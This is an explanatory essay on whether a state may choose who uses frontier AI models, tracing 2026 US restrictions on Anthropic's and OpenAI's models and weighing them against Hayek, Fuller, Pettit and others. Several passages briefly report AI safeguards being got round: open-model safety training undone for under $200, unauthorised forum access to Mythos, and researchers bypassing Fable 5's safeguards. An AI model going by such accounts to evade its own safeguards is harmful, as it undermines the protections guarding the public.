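# May a government choose who gets access to powerful AI systems?

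## What it means for a government to choose who may use an AI system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, build such models, and they decided for themselves who could use the newest ones until 2026, when the United States government became involved. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models. A White House official denied to CNBC, whose report circulated as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House approves private companies' releases. The underlying question of political philosophy is whether a democratic state may give a dangerous and valuable technology to some parties and refuse it to others.

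The question of who may use a technology arises only if someone can restrict access to it, which is possible for only some forms of AI models.

### Forms of access

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places ways of sharing a model on a scale, from models that a developer keeps wholly for its own use to models whose weights, code and training data anyone may download.

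Most people's access to frontier models falls somewhere in the middle of that scale. The weights stay on the company's servers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. A company can also withhold some of a model's functions. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it released one underlying model as two products. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the other, Claude Mythos 5, keeps the hacking-related abilities available to a vetted group of defenders and infrastructure operators.

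People who have a model's weights can run and modify it themselves. A hospital can use its own copy without sending patient data to anyone, and researchers can study how the model works or adapt it to a language that no large company has supported. They can also remove its refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of one of Meta's older open models for under $200 of computing.

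Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A company that serves a model lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Because users have to log in, the company can monitor and limit what each of them does, and it can cancel individual accounts. A company that hands over the weights gives up this control, and it cannot take the weights back or stop the recipient from passing them on.

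Several people have looked for ways to control who uses a model once it can be downloaded. Meta banned military use in the licence of its open models, but users allegedly put them to military use anyway, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts. The same paper suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the riskier models, which would control who gets the first copies but not who gets later ones. *OML* (2024) describes a technique that is still missing, one that would let a model's owner control who uses it and for what, even when it runs on the user's own machine. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that many people lack the hardware to run a large model they have downloaded, but that barrier excludes people by what they can afford, and nobody can adjust it for a particular applicant.

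A state that wants to choose who may use a model, and to be able to change its mind later, needs the model to stay on somebody's servers. Even then, its control is limited. Someone may steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed thefts as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. A rival may also publish weights that are nearly as good. The same report put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

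To exclude only some users, a company must also be able to identify them. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off every foreign national, the company switched both models off for all its customers, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* attributes this to the complexity of complying with such a rule.

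The company controls access to its AI system, so a government chooses users by telling the company who may have access. Shevlane noted in 2022 that governments could regulate decisions about access. Access is an unusual thing to regulate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the usual debate as one over whether the law should target models or their uses, and proposes that it mainly target the large firms that develop the models. Any of these laws can leave open which members of the public may use the models.

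### Dual use

Governments want to choose who may use frontier models because these models are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Computer security is the clearest example. Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let outsiders break in. A model that finds such a mistake helps both the maintainer who wants to fix it and the intruder who wants to exploit it.

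Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that skilled engineers had missed for 27 years. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours market-based access, is optimistic about such cases because a bank can run the model on its own source code, and once it has patched a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw again. This seems right, provided the bank gets the model at least as early as the attacker does and patches promptly.

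The standard example in biology is DNA synthesis, which predates today's AI models. Some laboratories print DNA sequences to order. Customers use the DNA for beneficial research but could in theory use it to make a biological weapon, so the laboratory has to screen its orders. Shevlane treats this as a forerunner of served AI, because the owner keeps the machine, takes requests, and checks who is asking for what. An AI model that answers questions about laboratory work raises the same problem, since an explanation that helps a vaccine researcher may also help a poisoner.

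Shevlane argues that a developer cannot release only the harmless half of such a tool, because users have either too little "how to" knowledge to do anything with it or enough to do what they like. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. Researchers at Microsoft therefore published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could then either get nothing out of it or find substitute code online and have the full chatbot working.

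A company that serves a model can refuse some functions by blocking individual requests. But in computer security, a defender and an attacker may send the same request, word for word ("find the flaws in this program"), and a filter that blocks one will block both. The company can then allow the defender and refuse the attacker only by considering who is asking.

### Four rules a state might follow

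Suppose a company has built a model that finds software flaws better than any earlier model, and runs it on its own servers. Four parties want to use it. A large bank wants to check the code behind its accounts. A security firm with six employees checks the systems of local businesses. A hospital runs ageing patient-record software and has one person in charge of protecting it. The fourth applicant is anonymous, and may be a thief or a hobbyist who reports flaws to the people who can fix them.

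The state could allow everyone to use the model, or no one, in which case the model stays unreleased. It could also publish conditions and require the company to admit anyone who meets them. For example, applicants might have to prove who they are, own the software they scan or have the owner's written permission, and keep the results secure. Or officials could approve named parties one by one.

| | Allow everyone | Allow no one | Published conditions | Named parties |
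|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Admitted | Refused | Admitted | Admitted if officials choose it |
| Small security firm | Admitted | Refused | Admitted, with its clients' written permission | Admitted if officials choose it |
| Hospital | Admitted | Refused | Admitted once it can keep the results secure | Admitted if officials choose it |
| Anonymous individual | Admitted | Refused | Refused until they give a name | Refused, since there is no name to approve |

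The last of these rules determines almost nothing about who gets access. Officials could admit the hospital and turn away the bank, or do the opposite, and follow the rule either way. Predicting their choice requires knowing the officials or their habits. R Street observes that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, heavily favoured large and well-known companies. A company made that list, but government officials would presumably be about as tempted to start with familiar names.

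Published conditions can favour some applicants too, in a quieter way. The bank already has a department that keeps sensitive files secure, and the six-person firm would have to pay for one. Whoever writes the conditions therefore does some of the choosing, even if nobody's name appears in them. (Lawyers' terms for the two arrangements vary; "open-criteria licensing" and "discretionary licensing" will do for the published conditions and the case-by-case approvals.)

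A rule that allows "no one" to use a model also needs a careful definition, because a ban on release still leaves the developer's own staff with access, and perhaps the government as well. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the June 2026 executive order on AI as envisaging a voluntary preview for the US government before any other party. If an intelligence agency gets the model and the public does not, the state has chosen itself as a user. On a strict reading, then, "allow no one" applies to the government too.

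A government can also combine the rules. Through a pair of products, Anthropic offers most of one model's functions to everyone and its hacking-related functions only to vetted users, and a government could order the same split. It could also use a staged release, starting with a short list of users and widening it in steps until the public has the model.

### Legitimacy

Suppose officials approve the bank and refuse the security firm. The firm might complain that the refusal was illegal, that it was stupid, or that the public is against it. It might also complain that the government had no right to make such a choice at all. This last complaint is about legitimacy, the moral right of a state to make and enforce a decision. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, similarly describes it as a ruling organisation's standing to exercise its authority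 and power.

Of the other complaints, the one about legality is the easiest to separate from the question of the government's right to decide. Even if a statute gives an official the power to refuse the firm access, the firm can still ask what gave the legislature the right to pass that statute.

Good policy is harder to separate from legitimacy, because a wise decision feels like one that somebody was entitled to make. But a stranger with excellent judgement about money still has no right to move yours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) attributes a similar distinction to the philosopher John Simmons, who held that the benefits of having a state can justify states in general without showing that any particular state may command you. John Rawls likewise held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust.

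Some philosophers separate the two less sharply. Jeremy Bentham tied a law's legitimacy to its contribution to citizens' happiness, and Fabienne Peter defends a hybrid view in which legitimacy depends partly on respect for the citizens' will. Her test case is a democratically elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change. A government that restricts a dangerous AI model on expert advice before any vote raises the reverse problem, because it may protect its people without first establishing what they want.

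Public acceptance causes the most confusion because "legitimacy" can also mean public acceptance. The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when its people believe in its authority. A survey could measure that belief. If nine in ten citizens approved of shutting out the security firm, the choice would be legitimate in something like Weber's sense, but the firm's complaint would still need an answer.

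Philosophers disagree about where the moral right comes from. Three accounts bear most directly on choosing who may use a technology.

The oldest of the three rests on consent. John Locke held that people are naturally free and that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it, expressly or tacitly. The security firm never agreed to let officials pick its tools, though on Locke's view its owners may have tacitly consented to the government as a whole by living under it. David Hume replied that nearly all actual states began in violence and that real consent cannot be obtained. Simmons still accepts the demanding version, in which only actual consent is enough.

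Other philosophers argue that a decision binds the people who lost because of how they and everyone else took part in making it. Thomas Christiano argues that only a democracy publicly treats its members as equals, and that the results of a fair process are legitimate whatever they are. His argument may support a legislature that votes for published conditions more than it supports an official with a private list. Jean-Jacques Rousseau set a stricter condition. He considered the general will the only source of legitimate law, and held that it goes wrong when it is directed at a particular individual. A rule that names the bank would seem to fail his test however many people voted for it.

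The remaining account is about whether the state can justify its power to the people subject to it. Immanuel Kant asked whether everyone could have consented to a law. Rawls asked whether all reasonable citizens can endorse the essentials of the constitution under which the state acts. He meant this test for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so applying it to a single access decision stretches it, but it still helps to separate acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones. The firm might resent but accept being refused because it has no secure place to keep the results, but it would not accept being refused because the bank's chairman is a friend of the minister. Critics reply that people disagree so deeply that the test either permits very little or counts as "reasonable" only those who already agree.

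### The question and four answers

A developer runs a frontier model on machines within a democratic state's jurisdiction. Many people could use the model well, and some could use it to do grave harm. Does the state have the moral right to let some parties use it and refuse others? If so, may it choose specific parties, or may it only set conditions that anyone may try to meet?

- On the all-or-nothing view, which is a reconstruction from premises that different writers hold and has no founding text of its own, the state may allow the model to everyone or withhold it from everyone, but may not choose among parties.
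- Defenders of selective and staged access hold that the state may let chosen parties in first when the danger is serious enough, provided that it means to widen the circle by steps.
- Defenders of published criteria hold that the state may keep people out only by conditions it has announced beforehand, and must let in every applicant who meets them.
- Defenders of developer choice hold that the company that built the model should decide who uses it, and that the state should not make the selection.

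## How the United States came to approve users of AI models in 2026

At the start of April 2026, American AI companies chose who could use their newest models. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had approved more than 100 organisations to use an Anthropic model, and officials were reportedly approving OpenAI's customers one at a time. Congress had passed no law giving the administration this role. The administration took it on through a private objection, an executive order, letters issued under export law and a request. Only the letters legally bound a developer.

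| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Form | Law cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos Preview | Private objection | None reported |
| 2 June | Planned early access for itself and for chosen partners | Executive order | The president's general authority |
| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter to Anthropic | Export control law |
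| By 25 June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | Request | None reported |
| 26 June | Let listed organisations use Mythos 5 | Second letter | Export control law |
| 30 June | Withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models | Third letter | Export control law |
| Early August | Finished a framework for future models | Unpublished document | The June executive order |

### The April objection

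Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and shared it with about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) explains that the company kept the model from the public because a tool so good at finding and exploiting software flaws could endanger critical infrastructure. Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations and that the White House opposed the plan.

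According to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which carried the news agency AFP's account of the Journal's story, officials were worried about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many new users without interfering with the government's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson answered, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is not a constraint".

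The security worry had some basis. Anthropic was already investigating how members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos without permission, and each new organisation adds accounts that someone could steal. The worry about computing power is harder to defend as a reason for keeping others out, because it treats the government as a customer competing with them for service. A government that turns a hospital away so that its own agencies get better service needs a justification other than the risk of stolen accounts.

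Relations between the White House and Anthropic were already poor. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to give the military unconditional use of it. By late April, the White House was looking for a way for agencies to use the technology again, while still opposing wider access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

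None of these reports mentions a legal order, and Anthropic said it was in talks with the government about "bringing additional parties in". Officials therefore seem to have relied on persuasion and on the company's wish to repair the relationship.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

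A developer that joined the framework could ask whether its model counted as covered. It could give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. It could also work with officials to select the trusted partners who would get the model early, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. This last provision made it official policy for the government to help choose a private company's users.

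The 30 days in Trump's order come before release to "other trusted partners", though many accounts, including that of S&P Global (2026), describe them as a period before public release. The order permits a staged release but does not require the later stages, and it sets no date for public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* concludes that a developer and the government could restrict a model to their chosen group indefinitely.

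Trump's order also leaves "trusted partner" undefined. Just Security cites a law firm, A&O Shearman, that noted the missing criteria and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of selection. The advice is sensible, but companies that can afford such lawyers can follow it more easily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order does not define a covered frontier model either, and that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out.

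In the order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities, and state and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The hospital with one security employee would apply with some official encouragement. But it could not sue under the order if officials passed it over, because a closing provision rules out any enforceable right against the government.

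Under another clause, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. A White House official later cited this clause as proof that companies need no permission. But it only stops agencies from claiming licensing power from that section. A separate clause preserves whatever authority they already have under other laws, and within ten days the Commerce Department was using some of it.

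Trump based the framework itself on his general authority under "the Constitution and the laws" and named no statute. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have made the framework compulsory without one, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The Atlantic Council writes that Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

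The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes. It can issue them quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need the formal sign-off that licence applications get from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The Anthropic letter had not gone through any interagency review.

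Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and Dawn published its report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, does such evaluations.

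Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. The company had reviewed the findings, considered them minor, and said that other publicly available models could produce them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter that weekend. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute and through a fair and transparent process, so it was objecting partly to how the government had acted and partly to the decision itself.

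The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to the controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to its concerns. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness. The company had tested the safeguards with the government in the weeks before launch, and a person close to it told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Both accounts could be largely accurate if officials spent hours asking for a fix while Anthropic asked for proof that one was needed. Neither side has published a record of the conversations.

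#### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Existing regulations also let the Commerce Department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries.

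Mayer Brown finds problems with both. Anthropic's customers use the model remotely and never receive it. The export-control bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it. The rule about military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country, including allies.

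The law firm concedes that the models' reported abilities gave the department factual grounds for concern about foreign intelligence services. That supports some restriction, but one aimed at those services would have been far narrower. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the larger change, from controlling transfers of sensitive technology to controlling its mere use. If the law allows this, the department can decide which foreigners may use almost any powerful online software.

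On 18 June several members of Congress wrote to the department, asking it to identify its legal authorities and explain how it had evaluated the models (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in federal court in Washington. Legion argues that the government exceeded its powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the suit began, which may have left the court with little to decide, and no ruling is known.

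### Two lists of approved users

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to the organisations named in an annex, along with their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described the organisations as more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic said they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

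Lutnick called the organisations in the annex "trusted partners" and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. This form of licensing is highly discretionary. The passages that reporters quoted contain no criteria for getting onto the list, so an organisation outside it could not tell from them what it lacked. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so the organisations on it could not count on staying there.

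The list was also entirely American. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. European officials, whose countries had raised no such concern, complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day, to a separate list of users. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked the company to start with a small set of government-approved partners while the administration built its testing framework. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Axios' source, the offices made the request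 because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI described the arrangement differently to its staff and to the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. In its public announcement, the company said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. That would give officials much less control than approving each customer. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman was explaining to staff why they could not launch as planned, and he told them that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach.

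No reported law required OpenAI to comply. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the company hardly had a choice because it had just watched the government force a competitor's best models off the market. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic order, which is some evidence against this. But Kessler's testimony in July supports the think tank's reading. When a congressman asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in Trump's order.

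### The end of the June restrictions

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him saying that the models no longer needed an export licence. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. According to the Atlantic Council, Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organisations.

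The limit on Mythos 5 outlasted the licence requirement, and since then it seems to have rested on an agreement that Anthropic and the government negotiated in private. Legion could take the June order to court, but an organisation that Anthropic turns away under a private understanding with officials would find it harder to show a judge what the government did.

GPT-5.6 took about a week longer. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. OpenAI then said the government had given it a green light (Fortune, 2026), and released the model to the public on 9 July.

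A White House official rejected the phrase, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases (*Scoop*, 2026). This seems correct as a statement of law, since no statute requires OpenAI to ask. But it is hard to accept as a description of the previous two weeks, because Altman had publicly blamed the government's request for the limited launch, and the company opened the model to everyone only after officials were satisfied.

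In mid-July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration now decides who gets new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen early users through their own cybersecurity programmes. The White House denied approving releases, but this does not rule out its approving early users, and Trump's order had already provided for officials to help select them.

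### The unpublished framework

Trump's deadline for the framework, which companies were supposed to join voluntarily, was 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that industry representatives would come in the next day to discuss it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the official gave no details of its contents, which the public could not read.

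By early September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. (Whether the government treated companies even-handedly is a separate question, and comes up later.)

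Developers of open models have particular reason to want the framework's text. The June order does not distinguish between a model that stays on a company's servers and one whose weights anyone can download, so the NSA could in principle designate either as a covered frontier model. But the procedure suits only models that stay on company servers. Officials could preview an open model and help pick its early users, but they could not choose among users once the weights were public. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework exempts open models, delays their release or discourages it altogether.

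Companies that wanted to become trusted partners also had little information. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". On 13 October the framework was still unpublished. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), outsiders could not establish which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

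Some members of Congress want a clearer legal basis for restricting access to AI models. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department the power that Lutnick assumed in his June letter. The Center for American Progress cites two more bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to write rules for restricting a model. The center would let a president impose temporary restrictions, but would require disclosure and court review.

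On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had signed a separate accord with the administration. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 the companies would have minimum standards for their internal controls, and would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. None of these commitments covers how the government chooses which organisations may use a model before the public can.

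## The case for access for all or for none

The six-person security firm that officials passed over in favour of the bank could say that they should have let both in or kept both out. No author has set out the whole argument for this view, but philosophers, a judge and several critics of AI policy have supplied most of the parts:

1. Access to a frontier model is a large economic and civic advantage.
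2. A state may give or deny advantages that large only by general rules, which it frames for classes of people and acts and never for named parties.
3. No general rule can pick out the parties who deserve trust.
4. So when a state picks them anyway, the chosen gain by official favour, and everyone else depends on what officials want.
5. So a state may legitimately release the model to everyone or refuse it to everyone, and may do nothing in between.

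Access for everyone has to mean permission for everyone, because no company could give everyone unlimited use. Running a frontier model takes so much computing power that serving one customer may mean turning another away, as Anton Leicht points out in *Cut Off*, an essay from before the June executive order. On the all-or-nothing view, the bank could still outbid the firm for access, but an official must not choose between them.

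The view also allows limits that apply to everyone. A state could require a model to refuse hacking requests from every user, provided that no favoured customer got a version without the limit.

### What the chosen users gain

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made an early case that access is a form of power. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards and licences for companies developing frontier models. Howard argued that people with the full version of a powerful model have far more power than people who reach it through a restricted service, and can use it to build the next model faster. He expected ambitious outsiders to buy, steal or bribe their way in, or to seek jobs in the companies and government departments that controlled access. He thought a licensing board might become the most powerful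 group in the world.

Howard's claim depended on AI becoming extremely powerful, and in 2023 he had little evidence of how large the advantage would be. Computer security now offers a plausible example. A security firm will struggle to sell its inspections if its competitors have access to a model that finds flaws other tools miss and it does not.

That advantage may not last long for any one model. With open models only months behind the best closed ones, the Stimson Center expects a freely available equivalent of Mythos within a year. Leicht argues, however, that by the time everybody has the old model, the favoured users are already working with its successor, and that having the best model is what matters between rivals. If he is right, repeated short head starts give the favoured users a lasting advantage, at least if officials keep choosing roughly the same ones.

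The civic half of the claim comes from Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI. In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in June 2026, he argued that AI is much more likely to turn out badly if only a very narrow group can use the frontier models. That group would probably be organisations that already have economic and political power, including the federal government, and the public would be unable to see how they used the models. He called this arrangement "fundamentally inconsistent with a democratic republic".

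A few weeks of exclusive access to one tool would hardly endanger a republic. Ball's worry depends on the lists lasting and the models getting stronger. Both seem possible, but the events of June 2026 didn't establish either. He also had a stake in the matter because his future employer sells access, though he wrote that the views were his own.

Ball adds an economic argument from Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread. Ding argues that a general-purpose technology benefits an economy only once organisations throughout that economy use it. Ball thinks that people discover what such a technology is for by using it, and that new organisations built around AI will find uses that existing ones miss. A government that approves a hundred institutions it already knows will mostly approve ones formed before the technology existed.

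If a country prospers through wide use of AI, that is a good reason to release a model widely, but it supports only half of the all-or-nothing view. Refusing everyone would then be the worst choice, worse than giving access to only a hundred organisations. Somebody who prefers "none" to "some" needs a reason based on fairness or freedom.

### Laws without names

Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), offers a reason based on freedom, starting from the difference between a command and a law. A command requires a particular person to do a particular thing, and it serves the purposes of whoever gives it. A law in its ideal form applies to people the lawgiver has never heard of, and it requires only that acts of a certain kind meet certain conditions. People can plan around such a law much as they plan around nature. Someone who knows that arson leads to jail is in about the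 same position as someone who knows that a bonfire on the living-room floor will burn the house down.

Hayek concludes that people who obey general laws are not obeying anybody's will, because the lawgiver did not know how the law would affect them. That isn't true of people who need an official's approval. He therefore argues that a true law should not single out specific persons or groups, and he contrasts *leges*, the Latin word for laws, with *privi-leges*. He thinks the rule of law excludes in principle decisions about "who is to be allowed to provide different services or commodities". The security firm wants the model in order to provide a service, so an official who refuses it access comes close to making such a decision.

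An obvious difficulty is that governments favour named parties all the time, such as when they order a warship from one shipyard or give a research grant to one laboratory. Hayek can allow this because he separates a government's management of its own resources from its management of private citizens' efforts. On his view, the navy may pick its shipyard, but officials may not decide which private companies can buy from another private company. This distinction fits the events of 2026 well, since Anthropic and OpenAI owned the models. If the government had built Mythos itself, the firm's complaint would be much weaker.

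Hayek allows rules that apply only to some people, such as the blind or those above a certain age. He judges whether such a distinction is fair by who supports it. If most people both inside and outside the group favour it, it probably serves them all. If only those inside favour it, it is a privilege, and if only those outside do, it is discrimination.

A list of organisations that run power stations and payment systems might pass this test, because people not on the list still want their electricity supply protected. But such a list fails another of Hayek's tests. He says that equality before the law is incompatible with helping or harming known people in a predictable way, and whoever wrote the annex to the commerce secretary's June letter knew exactly whom it would help.

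The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gives a different argument for general rules in *The Morality of Law*. He describes eight ways a ruler can fail to make law, one of which is to have no rules and decide each matter as it arises. Subjects then have no rules to follow, as happened to organisations that wanted to join the June list. But Fuller treats the ban on proper names in legislation as a matter of fairness, separate from what makes law possible. His argument is therefore a clearer objection to a list without reasons than to choosing who gets access.

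### Whether a rule can identify the trustworthy

Officials who accept all this could still try to write a rule that gives access only to organisations that will use the model well and guard it properly. The all-or-nothing view holds only if they would fail, and they might for several reasons.

Officials choosing who gets access would need to know a great deal about each applicant. Hayek argues that nobody can judge how well other people use their opportunities without knowing their skill, their attention and everything else that guides what they do, and that the main reason for leaving people free is that we lack this knowledge. He was criticizing the idea that people should earn what they morally deserve, which is a different question from who should have access to software. But an official deciding whether six people in a small office deserve a powerful tool has to guess at much the same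 things.

Scarcity is another problem. If a thousand organisations meet the conditions and the company has computing power for only a hundred, the conditions do not determine which hundred get access. Hayek makes a similar point about price controls. When a low legal price leaves more buyers than goods, somebody has to decide who may buy, and he thinks such decisions are bound to be arbitrary. His solution was to let the price rise. A queue or a lottery would also work, so rules are still possible under scarcity, though awkward.

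Officials can also write a rule that looks general but covers only the parties they have already chosen. Hayek's example is a German customs tariff of 1902, whose drafters wanted to favour one source of cattle without openly breaking a promise to treat trading partners alike. The tariff set a special rate for brown or dappled cows reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent at least a month each summer above 800 metres. An official could similarly pick out four particular banks by the size of their payment systems, without naming them. Hayek admits that nobody has found a test that always distinguishes a genuine class from one drawn up to fit chosen members.

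Experience offers some support too. Fuller thought that agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission, which gave out American broadcasting licences, had begun by deciding case by case in the hope that standards would emerge, and that the hope had largely failed. In June 2026 Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer would have to do before officials felt comfortable with a broad release.

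None of this shows that a rule is impossible, and Hayek himself thought one was possible for some dangerous goods. He accepted that a state may let only people with certain intellectual and moral qualities sell poisons or firearms, so long as everyone who qualifies can claim a licence and an independent court can enforce the claim. A model that finds ways into other people's computers is more like poison than like an ordinary good. Defenders of published criteria therefore reply that fair conditions already satisfy the demand for generality, and anyone who rules out everything between "all" and "none" has to explain why the firm's written permission from its clients is not a qualification that a court could check.

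The claim is more believable if it is limited to the first weeks after a company builds an unfamiliar model. Officials may not yet know enough to write decent conditions, and any choice they make will be a matter of judgement. That would make choosing illegitimate only for those weeks, which is far less than the all-or-nothing view asserts.

### Living at an official's discretion

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains what would be wrong with such a choice even if officials made it honestly. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if that power is never used. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could at any moment. The slave therefore watches the master's moods and tries to please him.

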